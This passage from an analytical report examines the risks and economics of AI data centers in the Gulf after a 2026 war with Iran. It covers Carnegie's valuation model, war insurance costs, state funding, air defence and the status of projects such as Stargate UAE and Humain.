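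Still, the assessments from 2024 and 2025 had missed this route to realignment. In the earlier CSIS study of the UAE, the risk was that Abu Dhabi might turn to China if American technology fell behind, while Egan feared that the UAE might grow strong enough to need no partner. In Farsakh's account, the UAE might realign even if American technology remains the best in the world and the UAE still needs it, because the protection that was supposed to come with it no longer looks worth the danger.

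### Military use of the commercial cloud

An article in Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, makes the stronger claim that Washington itself turned the data centers into targets. The institute is a think tank that favours American military restraint. To get Nvidia's chips, G42 and Humain had to give up Huawei equipment and other Chinese technology, a condition the article calls a "loyalty test". The American military then used commercial clouds in the war. News organisations reported that it used Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets. Iran concluded that the data centers were part of the war effort, and G42 became one of only two non-American firms on its target list.

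Both this article and Farsakh assert that the infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American forces. But AWS has data centers on several continents, and the reports that the military used Claude on AWS don't establish that any of this work ran in the UAE or Bahrain. DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claims, so it is still unclear whether the Gulf data centers did any military work.

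The two articles also shouldn't count as separate confirmation, because they share several phrases almost word for word, including the line that Gulf states had wanted data sovereignty and got something closer to its inverse. Neither names a document or official to support the claim about where the targeting data was processed.

Iran's own explanations have varied. In March the semi-official Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to "identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work, which supports Responsible Statecraft's account. AWS, however, described a drone that had landed near the site. In April Iran linked its threat against Stargate UAE to American attacks on power plants. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), the IRGC said its July attack was a response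 to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear plant. In the last two cases Iran presented the data centers as valuable targets for retaliation, regardless of what was running on them.

Another difficulty for the argument about loyalty is that the Amazon regions Iran hit opened well before the May 2025 deals with G42 and Humain. Iran may have resented those deals, but the sites it attacked would have existed without them.

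If Iran attacked because of military work, companies could make Gulf data centers safer by keeping that work out of them and proving that they had done so. This would achieve little if Iran attacked because the sites were American, expensive and within range. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, expects more attacks on data centers if they become hubs for military information, and told Kahn that "basically no one" was thinking systematically about risks to such infrastructure. His prediction is sensible, but it doesn't establish why Iran attacked in March.

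Responsible Statecraft also points out that Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf. This is the most concrete reason for realignment in any of these commentaries. A ruler who believed this claim would see a Chinese-run site as safer from Iran than an American one, even if its chips were slower. The same ruler might demand a veto over American military work in local data centers, and could use control over permits and electricity to enforce the demand. That would be coercive leverage, but the motive would be much more sympathetic than the ones Aschenbrenner imagined.

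### What Gulf governments have done since

So far the Gulf states have not acted on that reasoning by switching suppliers. The UAE supported the United States in the war and accepted the better export category in July. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company with mostly American owners. That would bring G42 further under American law but, by Responsible Statecraft's reasoning, also make it a more obvious target. Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia in October, and in November Gulf funds were discussing a new investment in an American AI company.

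The best evidence for a shift is modest. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, put more money into a data center near Paris anchored by the French AI company Mistral. Aramco invested in and partnered with Pasqal, a French quantum-computing firm. Just Security interprets both investments as signs of a desire to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. They look like ordinary diversification, and neither replaces an American supplier in the Gulf. France is also an American ally, so Washington would lose much less than if the money had gone to Huawei.

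Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence cooperation agreement on November 30, Borbon and colleagues reported. This fits Farsakh's forecast that Gulf states would rely less on decisions made in Washington. But the agreement concerns armed forces, not chips, and two American partners can cooperate more closely with each other without abandoning the United States. Farsakh treats the decision by Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, to go ahead with a $20 billion data-center partnership in Qatar as a sign that long-term capital is staying. That decision is stronger evidence of confidence in Qatar than of Qatar's loyalty to American technology.

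Companies have shown the clearest hesitation. Pure Data Centres, a British developer with some American backing, paused investment decisions on its expansion in Abu Dhabi, and Responsible Statecraft reports that insurance has become much more expensive. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus and eventually to use a fifth of its capacity, but it had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted on the Free Republic forum. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal's request for comment, but it told Reuters that month that it was making good progress in the UAE.

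Emirati officials began reviewing the design of the campus soon after the first attacks and now plan to spread it out and protect it better. They are preparing to host American chips through another war, which would make little sense if they planned to give them up. But nine months is a short time to replace a technology supplier, especially when China still makes fewer and weaker chips. Even a Gulf government that had lost faith in Washington would have good reason to keep buying from Nvidia until it had another supplier.

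## Carnegie's estimate of what war costs a data center in the UAE

In June 2026, three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, estimated how much value a data center in the UAE would lose if the war with Iran was short, and how much if it was long (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*). They counted delays and higher construction and insurance costs, but not the chance that the owner loses the site altogether.

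The new model's builders belong to the circle that produced several of the earlier warnings. Sam Winter-Levy co-wrote the CSIS study of the UAE and the pre-war article about drones. Alasdair Phillips-Robins advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from 2023 to 2025.

### How the model values a site

The researchers considered the same hypothetical 100 MW data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. That is a large site, but too small to train the leading models. The researchers expect similar results for a 1 GW site because most costs grow in proportion to size.

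The model adds up twelve years of revenue and subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, cooling, staff and taxes. It then adds a terminal value, an estimate of what the business is worth at the end of that period. The total, in today's money, is the site's life-cycle value, which is about $10 billion for a site in the United States.

The cost data come from a construction-price index, Epoch AI, industry research and interviews. Much of the relevant information is secret, so the researchers trust the trends more than any single figure. They assume that an hour on one of Nvidia's GB200 chips sells for $10 at first and for less as newer chips arrive, that the chips are busy 70% of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years.

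Carnegie also assumes that a site earns the same revenue wherever it is. To test this, it compared Google's and Amazon's cloud prices, which differed by no more than 10% across most of the ten countries. But those prices date from January 2026, before the war. Customers may now want a discount for computing in a country within range of Iranian missiles.

### Why speed matters most

In the model, a site in the UAE starts running 22 months after approval, against 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These are averages of two approaches: waiting for a grid connection, and running on gas turbines until the connection is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated what various setbacks would cost a US site:

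| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

A new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, but a year's delay costs much less than the over $2 billion it would earn in that time. The model postpones the revenue without cancelling it, and the site still operates for twelve years, so the owner mainly loses the value of having the money sooner. The researchers discount future money at 6% a year after inflation, their estimate of the cost of capital for large technology companies. At that rate, money that arrives a year late is worth 5.7% less today. On $10 billion, that is about $570 million, close to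 the model's own figure. The cost of delay therefore depends heavily on the discount rate.

Before the war, the UAE ranked first of the ten countries in the model, with a site there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. Speed was probably the main reason. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* also compared 100 MW sites in the two countries, but left out differences in grid-connection times. It found that total costs were similar and that energy was cheaper in the United States.

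The evidence for the 22-month figure is thin. It comes largely from Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, and Epoch's researchers have only "moderate-to-low confidence" in their timelines outside the United States. Twenty-two months from the announcement in May 2025 is March 2027. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi were entering commissioning in December 2026, so they could still meet that date.

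Khazna is also building a site in Ajman, in the UAE, and that project has gone worse. At 100 MW, it is the same size as the data center in the model. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* notes that it was running more than a year late, with completion due in December 2026, so it must have missed its original date before the war began. At the model's US prices, a delay that long would cost more than the UAE's whole advantage.

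### The short war and the long war

The researchers changed three inputs for the UAE and left the United States as it was:

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Added cost of everything except IT equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |
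| Rank among ten countries | First | Not given | Sixth |

Measured from the pre-war lead, the short war costs a UAE site 5.2% of a US site's value, or about $520 million, and the long war costs it 11.3%, or about $1.1 billion. If delays cost as much in the UAE as in the United States, delay accounts for about two thirds of the short-war loss and half of the long-war loss. Building costs and insurance make up the rest. The researchers also tested an 18-month delay with no other changes, and the UAE ranked fourth. In a long war, then, the added costs do more harm than another six months of delay would.

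The 1.7% gap is too small to mean much, so a short war leaves the two countries roughly level. The model counts money by whole years, so a delay that pushes a chip purchase into the next year can make a site look more valuable. Partly for this reason, a six-month delay costs about $80 million more than half of what a one-year delay costs. That $80 million is nearly half the size of the gap.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call both estimates highly uncertain and don't say how likely either war is. The extra 10% and 20% account for disrupted shipping, since the war had affected the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah. The researchers name other costs, including fortifications, backup capacity and hazard pay, but don't add them separately to the scenarios.

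Emirati officials have since considered several of these measures, including interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, and underground construction, according to The Straits Times. Reuters could not establish how they would affect the budget or timetable. Stronger buildings might be affordable, because everything except IT equipment makes up only about 30% of the capital cost in the model, so raising that part by 20% adds 6% to the total. Backup chips in another country would be more expensive, since duplicating a fifth of the IT equipment would add 14%.

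The real war looks closer in length to the long scenario. *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) reports that talks between the United States and Iran were still deadlocked in early December.

The first buildings in Abu Dhabi have nonetheless been delayed less than even the short scenario assumes. Before the war, they were due to be completed in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). Khazna announced their completion about ten weeks after that quarter ended. But both buildings were already partly up in November 2025, so their progress is weak evidence about delays at a site where construction hasn't started.

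### What war insurance costs

Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners have to buy war cover from specialist insurers. In *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said that a policy paying up to $100 million for damage from war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by early April.

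That is 5% of the sum insured, while the premium in the model's long-war scenario is 1% of the whole site's capital cost. Halving Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi puts the capital cost of 100 MW at about $3.8 billion. One percent of that is $38 million a year, which at Peiser's price would buy $760 million of cover, a fifth of the site's cost. Full cover would cost $190 million a year.

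No insurer was offering full cover. Before the war a developer could insure a single property for up to $3 billion, Peiser said, but by April the most he could probably arrange was $100 million, less than 3% of the cost of the site. *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* (Abbott, 2026) reports that some underwriters stopped taking on new business in the first week of the war. The model includes the price of insurance but not the much larger problem that the owner couldn't buy enough of it.

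Premiums may have been near their peak in April. In July, Middle East Insurance Review (2026) reported that they would probably ease gradually if a lasting accord was reached, and that many clients had put off buying specialised cover because of the cost. Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record* cites insured losses of up to $3 billion and describes government-supported cover as a sign of strain in the market.

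Some of the insurance shortage has nothing to do with the Gulf. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured because data centers have outgrown the insurance market. Carnegie's model assumes that a hyperscaler pays for the site out of its own profits, and such a company could survive an uninsured loss of $3.8 billion. A developer that needs to borrow may not get a loan without insurance, so the shortage could stop smaller companies from building while Microsoft or Amazon continues.

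### What the model leaves out

In both war scenarios, the site opens late, then earns as much over twelve years as the same site would in Texas. The estimate accounts for destruction only through the insurance premium, and it leaves out seizure and the host government's leverage.

A simple calculation, which is not Carnegie's, shows roughly how much the risk of losing a data center could reduce its owner's expected revenue. If the owner has a chance p each year of losing the site permanently, whether to a missile or a government decree, the chance of still having it in year t is (1−p)^t. If the site would otherwise earn the same amount every year, the expected share of revenue that the owner keeps over 12 years is the average of (1−p)^t for t = 1 to 12.

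| Yearly chance of total loss | Expected loss of revenue over twelve years | Chance that the owner still has the site after twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 94% |
| 1% | 6% | 89% |
| 2% | 12% | 78% |
| 5% | 27% | 54% |

Nobody has a good estimate of p, the yearly chance of total loss, but it is probably well below the 5% that Peiser's price might suggest. An insurer that charges 5% a year breaks even if it pays out in full once every twenty years, but the price also reflects the insurer's need for profit and the scarcity of cover. A single drone could also do $100 million of damage, enough to use up the whole policy, and leave most of a $3.8 billion site standing.

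It is tempting to set the 6% in this table beside the model's 7.8% for a long war, but one is a share of revenue and the other a share of life-cycle value. They differ in three ways:

- Life-cycle value counts later money for less. At the model's 6% discount rate, a 1% yearly chance of loss costs 5.6% of revenue instead of 6.3%.
- Life-cycle value is what remains after costs. The owner of a destroyed site has already paid for the chips, so profit falls by a larger percentage than revenue. In the model, 5% more revenue raises life-cycle value by about 8.5%. That ratio doesn't carry over exactly, because a site that no longer exists needs no electricity or new chips.
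- Life-cycle value includes the terminal value, which the owner gets only if the site survives all twelve years. A 1% yearly chance of loss cuts it by 11%.

The terminal value is a large part of the total. The model sets it at eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, or about four times those earnings in present value. Much of a Gulf site's estimated value therefore depends on who governs the country, and on what terms, more than a decade from now.

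Investors often deal with such risks by demanding a higher return. A 2% yearly chance of losing everything has nearly the same effect as raising the discount rate from 6% to 8%. The researchers took their 6% from the finances of large technology companies and describe no higher rate for riskier countries. Using one would be the easiest way to include political risk in the model, though someone would still have to choose the number.

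Pressure from the host government could be expensive even if the site never closes. If a 5% fall in revenue lowers the site's life-cycle value by as much as a 5% rise increases it, a government that demanded 5% of revenue would reduce that value by 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's pre-war advantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has already sunk money into its territory.

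A financial model can't capture some losses. The owner loses the same income whether a missile destroys the chips or the host government seizes them, but seizure is worse for the US government because someone else can then use the chips. A spy who copies model weights may not reduce the data center's revenue at all.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

The researchers' political argument concerns dangers that "the market may not price in". A government that hosts data centers can tax them, regulate them and influence who uses them. The researchers compare this to the power of oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit percentage of world supply could do real harm if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. AI data centers will probably draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, so a finished 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi could account for nearly 5% of the total.

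Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin of CSIS had argued that no Gulf government could impose an oil-style embargo on computing, because it would still need American chips. The two views are compatible if the cut-off is short, since a host can switch off the power immediately but would feel the loss of new chips only gradually.

The researchers have broader reasons for wanting AI infrastructure in democracies. Autocrats have traditionally needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and armies, which may turn on them, but AI could reduce their dependence on both. A serious AI accident is also more likely under authoritarian governments because they tend to suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster.

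They object to the Gulf in particular because of its ties to China, its governments' interest in surveillance, and the danger of war. The United States has spent heavily to bring chip manufacturing home from one geopolitical hotspot, they write, so it should not move its next critical technology to another. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centers will need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

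Carnegie's researchers want Washington to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, and to build mainly with a loose network of democracies. Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe a cool climate and wind, and Australia sunshine. Members could approve each other's investments faster, and Washington could give them preferential access to American chips. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have given a limited group of close allies such access, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The researchers suggest negotiating a more durable version with allies.

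The model's results show how difficult this would be. All nine of the other countries are democracies, and even after a long war the UAE ranks ahead of four of them. A company that looks only at returns would choose wartime Abu Dhabi over Germany. For that reason, faster permits and grid connections are at the top of the paper's domestic recommendations.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. This weakens the objection that the Gulf states could turn to China if America held back, so restraint would not keep AI infrastructure out of autocracies. The Gulf states have political commitment, capital and cheap electricity, as the Baker Institute (2026) points out, but they would also need a supply of chips.

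The best objection to avoiding the Gulf is that the democracies may lack the electricity to run the chips themselves. They would lose nothing by keeping a chip out of Abu Dhabi if they could run it in Texas or Finland instead. But if they are short of power, that chip might otherwise sit in a warehouse, and a Gulf site adds to the computing that American companies control. The paper supports the view that power is the scarce resource. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that power is the company's biggest problem, and it warns that delays could leave chips in storage. Until the democracies build faster, avoiding the Gulf would therefore leave them with less computing capacity.

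That is a good reason to use Gulf sites for capacity that American companies could do without, but a much weaker reason to put a large share of their computing there. The researchers don't say how large a share would be too large, although Representative John Moolenaar had proposed a 10% limit for frontier training a year earlier. Their model can't be used to calculate a limit either, because it values one site at a time, and the danger they describe comes from having many sites in the same place.

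## The assessments that expect Gulf construction to continue

Carnegie's model estimates what a war would cost a data center in the UAE, but not whether a war would make anyone stop building. Five assessments from March to September 2026 address that question, and all forecast that the Gulf will remain a major builder of AI data centers.

DGA Group, which advises companies on political risk, published *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026) in the second week of the war. The firm expected most investors to keep seeing the danger as "manageable". Later in March, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors were spreading their investments without abandoning the region. Justin Alexander of Rice University's Baker Institute finished an optimistic paper just before the war, then added a section on the fighting and published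 it in April.

Soliman (2026) argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, that the Gulf's basic advantages hadn't changed. He had also written the Middle East Institute's January memo. In September, the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), a Washington think tank, published Jesse Marks's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, which discusses American public opinion.

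### State money

Soliman first argues that Gulf governments can be patient investors. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion and writes that no other class of investor is paying such sums. That is an exaggeration, since Alexander reports that four American technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. But a sovereign wealth fund doesn't have to satisfy shareholders every quarter, so it can keep building through a war that might deter a listed company.

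Alexander estimates that the Gulf funds hold more than $5 trillion in assets. At Soliman's prices, the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost 3% to 5% of that. However, the money belongs to several governments, and the war has hurt some much more than others. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked about a third of Saudi Arabia's crude exports and all of Kuwait's. Alexander forecast large budget deficits for Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar in 2026 but thought the UAE might still run a surplus, so the argument about patient capital is strongest for Abu Dhabi.

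Soliman also argues that threatened states invest more in the industries they care about. He cites Taiwan's chip industry, Ukraine's arms makers and South Korea's industrial push after the United States signalled a partial troop withdrawal in 1969. These are good precedents for what a Gulf government might do, but weaker ones for its American partners. Foreign arms companies went to Ukraine because the war created demand for their products, whereas a cloud company gains nothing from operating under fire. Soliman accepts that the hyperscalers are less patient and that some are waiting to see how the war ends, but he adds that Gulf states often provide a project's capital, which takes much of the risk off the American company.

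This argument would fail if a Gulf government stopped paying. Humain is a good test because Saudi Arabia already expected a deficit of about 6% of GDP before the war. In November 2026 the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain and agreed to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during the year (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Humain was then planning 3 GW by 2030, up from the 1.9 GW Soliman had reported in May. At Soliman's prices, 3 GW would cost $90 billion to $150 billion, so Aramco's cash would cover 2% to 3%.

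Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported two state loans that Humain received in November. Alexander's paper incorrectly says that the lender had already provided $1.2 billion in January. Nexithon Technologies describes the January deal as a non-binding framework, with just over half of the amount becoming firm commitments through the November loans.

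Saudi Arabia is still funding construction, but it has so far spent far too little for the capacity it has announced. Nearly all of this money comes from the state and its companies, so it is weak evidence of whether outside investors share the government's confidence. A public share sale would be better evidence. Humain was preparing for one in September but had not announced a date or size, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

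### Electricity and distance

Soliman's second argument is that energy is cheap, and Alexander gives more detailed evidence for this. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia awarded a solar project at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour and a wind project at 1.3 cents. In Abu Dhabi, the energy company Masdar is building a 5.2 GW solar plant with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, due in 2027. Masdar had planned to use the plant to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but will now use it mainly for data centers. Fully charged, the batteries could run a 1 GW site for 19 hours, or the whole 5 GW campus for almost four hours.

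The climate reduces this advantage. For every unit of electricity that goes into computing, Gulf data centers use about 0.8 units for cooling and other needs, compared with a world average of 0.54.

Soliman writes that if the United States bombed Iran's power plants, Iran would almost certainly attack energy sites in the Gulf, and that lasting damage there could end the supply of cheap electricity on which the energy argument depends. He wrote in May that this had not happened. In September the Congressional Research Service listed damage to Emirati energy sites, but that damage was still far short of the widespread disruption he had in mind.

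Soliman's third argument is that the Gulf is close to South Asia. A request from there takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach a Gulf data center and return, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds for one on the US East Coast. Soliman doesn't compare the Gulf with India, where a data center would be even closer to Indian users. The delay also matters less for a long written answer, which may take a model several seconds to produce, than for live translation or a video game.

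The war provided a rough test of how much distance matters. Most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions after the March strikes, evidently preferring a slower connection to none. Semafor cites the research firm DC Byte, which said that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers had been affected and that operators had rerouted major workloads. But counting buildings understates the damage, because the strikes impaired two of Amazon's three Emirati zones.

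Semafor expected Europe to benefit as companies stored data in more places. A private equity manager told the outlet that interest in European data centers was stronger than expected. Analysts thought Amazon might also earn more, since customers would have to pay for extra copies of their data. The war could therefore increase total spending on data centers while reducing the Gulf's share.

There is less evidence of a shift to India. G42 announced a supercomputer there with the chipmaker Cerebras in February, before the war began, so that project is not evidence that work is leaving the Gulf.

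### Air defence

Soliman thinks the war showed that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible". He counts 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones launched by Iran up to May 6, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones hit something, so about 95% did no direct damage. He describes that 95% as intercepted, although some may have missed.

That record is impressive for a whole country but less reassuring for a single building. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, ten drones aimed at the same site have a 40% chance of at least one hit, and fifty have a 92% chance. These figures assume that each drone succeeds or fails independently and that the defences are no stronger around the data center than elsewhere. Extra interceptors would lower the chance of a hit, while a salvo large enough to overwhelm them would raise it.

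A successful attack on a well-defended AI campus would be the best evidence against Soliman's view. Iran is not known to have hit Stargate UAE. It claimed a July attack on Amazon's sites in Bahrain and said it had used cruise missiles, which Soliman's figures don't cover. For now, his interception figures support the view that the Gulf can defend most places most of the time. That may be enough for a government but not for a company with billions of dollars in one place.

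### American demand

Marks's argument depends more on American resistance to data centers than on the Gulf's strengths. He cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and an Annenberg survey in which local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed such centers.

OpenAI announced plans with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of computing systems and with the chip company Broadcom for another 10 GW, which together is four times the capacity of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Equipment is also scarce, since the United States imported 71% of the large transformers it needed in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid components could worsen the shortage. Marks concludes that companies will look abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are positioning themselves to take some of the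 work.

The polls show why companies might want to leave, but opposition in one county doesn't stop them from building in another. Marks cites an International Energy Agency estimate that about 20% of planned data-center projects could face delays if grids don't improve, which means about 80% may not. Marks would be wrong if the United States built enough at home or stopped its companies from going abroad.

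In November, anger over data centers helped elect Democrats who had promised to restrain them, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). On November 19, however, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. The bill still needed House approval.

The next day Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas. He gave no rate or starting date and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials about the idea, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). The only project he singled out was in Finland, one of the democracies in Carnegie's comparison.

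DGA had expected the administration to keep encouraging American technology companies to make deals in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Washington's easing of restrictions on chip exports to the UAE in July was consistent with that forecast, but the tax Trump has threatened would reverse the policy if it applied to the Gulf. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described the tax as a policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

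The optimistic assessments mostly focused on the threat from Iran or the risk that investors would lose confidence. None of the five predicted that the American president might penalise companies for building abroad. Trump could still drop the idea or exempt the Gulf, so it is too early to call this omission a forecasting failure.

### What happened to the projects

By April, Alexander had found no announced cancellations of AI projects inside the Gulf states, and the largest projects were still going ahead in December. The latest known decisions are more mixed:

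| Project or company | Latest known position | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of the UAE–US AI Campus | Buildings complete, testing begun, preparations for the next phase under way | G42 |
| Later phases of the campus | Under redesign, probably across several sites | Not settled publicly |
| Khazna's 100 MW site in Ajman | Late since before the war, but near delivery in December | G42's data-center arm |
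| Humain | New shareholder, new loans and construction at Oxagon | Saudi state and its companies |
| Brookfield's partnership in Qatar | Going ahead | Canadian investment firm and Qatari state |
| Pure Data Centres in Abu Dhabi | Decisions on expansion paused | Private developer |
| Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | Replacing damaged equipment, no completion date | Amazon |
| OpenAI in Abu Dhabi | New partnerships in November, but no campus lease by mid-September | Not public for its share of the campus |

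Telecompaper reported in December that work had started on the campus's next phase. This is better evidence for the optimists than the completion of the first buildings, because G42 is preparing to spend more after nine months of conflict.

OpenAI's new agreements, which Lee describes as covering energy, investment and public services, show that the company wants to do business in Abu Dhabi. They are weaker evidence that construction will continue, because a company can sell AI to an Emirati ministry while running the model elsewhere.

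Alexander thought confidence could suffer for years if Iran became seriously unstable or if the United States or Israel periodically bombed its weapons programmes. He thought confidence could recover quickly if the war ended in a credible agreement or if all sides found it too harmful to repeat. DGA also expected the Gulf's attractions to outweigh the risks once the fighting stopped, but warned that continuing volatility might eventually make investors reconsider.

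With more American bombing in July and no agreement by December, the situation was closer to Alexander's bad scenario than his good one, yet state-backed construction continued. His forecast has so far held up better than the conditions he attached to it, probably because Gulf governments are willing to build without the confidence that private investors want. DGA observed no significant capital flight, but it was too early in the war for that to settle the question.

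### Whether the United States would keep control

Most of these arguments are about whether the data centers will exist, but some of the reasons for expecting construction to continue would also weaken American control. A Gulf state that pays for the buildings and chips to spare an American company the risk will also have a stronger claim to own them. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the patient capital Soliman describes has already had that effect.

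Trump's tax could also leave American companies controlling less of the construction in the Gulf without stopping it. To avoid a penalty for building abroad, an American company might rent capacity from G42 or Humain, if the final rules allowed it. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty over US policy and turmoil at Nvidia could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

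Saudi Arabia also wants to influence the market. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks describes Saudi interest in an exchange for computing power that would let the kingdom shape long-term prices, as OPEC does for crude oil. Saudi Arabia is far too small a supplier to do this today, and it would still depend on American chips. But a government with that aim would not be content to provide only land and electricity for someone else's computers. Nexithon similarly argues, in discussing Humain's loan for grid connections, that whoever controls the connection can set terms for the companies that need it.

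Alexander is more reassuring. He writes that the bilateral agreements require the chips to be used in data centers that American companies operate. That fits poorly with the deals Chavez had compared in 2025, in which Humain was to own and run the systems it bought from Nvidia. Alexander correctly expected that the United States might ease chip exports to keep its Gulf partners close. He also thought a sharp break with Washington unlikely, but a friendly government can still want more control over its own data centers.

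Of the five assessments, DGA's gives the most attention to technology leaking to China, a risk DGA considered as important in the long term as the war. DGA expected the administration to replace the Biden-era diffusion rule with one that would limit some exports of computing power. The administration had dropped that plan by July, but in November the Commerce Department issued interim rules against Chinese access to American AI technology. The rules cover rented computing power and chips rerouted through third countries, according to The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*.

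Its author, Elizabeth Dent, thinks the Gulf is still exposed because a Chinese contractor or cloud customer could gain access with or without the host's knowledge. She wants independent checks of G42's operations, ownership and partnerships. None of the optimists' evidence about money, electricity or interceptors addresses that concern. Yousef al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, told a conference in May that his country was "all in on American tech". This is a useful statement of policy, but he had good reason to say it to an American audience, and buying American chips doesn't give the United States control over their use.

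By March, according to Semafor, G42 had built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. This suggests that its American data centers give Washington some leverage, although the first 200 MW of the new campus may narrow the gap in capacity.

### Funding and interests

The Middle East Institute says it accepts donations, keeps editorial control and publishes a list of its donors. Soliman's sources may be a bigger reason for caution than the donations. He relies on conversations with Gulf officials and unnamed people in the industry, both of whom benefit if investors think the projects are safe, and he doesn't identify the source of his missile and drone figures. His article also defends a policy that his institute had recommended before the war, a Gulf-wide network of AI data centers that it called a "force multiplier" for the United States. But not all of the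 institute's fellows play down the damage. Daniel Benaim, who served in the Biden State Department, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for the Gulf states in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times.

DGA sells advice to companies on political and commercial risk, and its paper ends with an invitation to contact the firm. DGA doesn't say in the paper whether any of its clients have invested in Gulf data centers. That matters because "manageable" is a judgement about how much risk a client should accept, and the paper includes no probability or expected loss to check it against.

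Alexander discloses that a Gulf government asked him in late 2025 for advice on an AI training course for ministers. He doesn't say in the paper's main text whether he took the work. The Baker Institute notes that the paper had no editorial review. Semafor's private equity manager is anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the manager owned any of the European assets that were attracting interest.

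The critics have interests too. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund could profit from its bets on power generation if companies followed his advice to build gas-powered clusters in America. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary whose department wrote the diffusion rule, and the Carnegie paper he co-wrote recommends a more durable version of that rule. Responsible Statecraft's argument that American military activity made the data centers targets supports the Quincy Institute's wider case for military restraint. Congressional Democrats had a political reason to attack a Republican president's deals.

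An author's funding doesn't always predict their conclusions. The Emirati government paid some of the travel costs for the CSIS visit in 2024, yet the resulting study was wary of G42. Some claims are easy to check no matter who makes them. Soliman forecast that Gulf governments would keep paying, for example, and so far he has been right. Readers have more reason to discount claims based on private conversations, such as Soliman's report that the hyperscalers could quickly speed up their projects, or Farsakh's account of doubts in the royal courts.

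## How the assessments rank war, realignment and regime change

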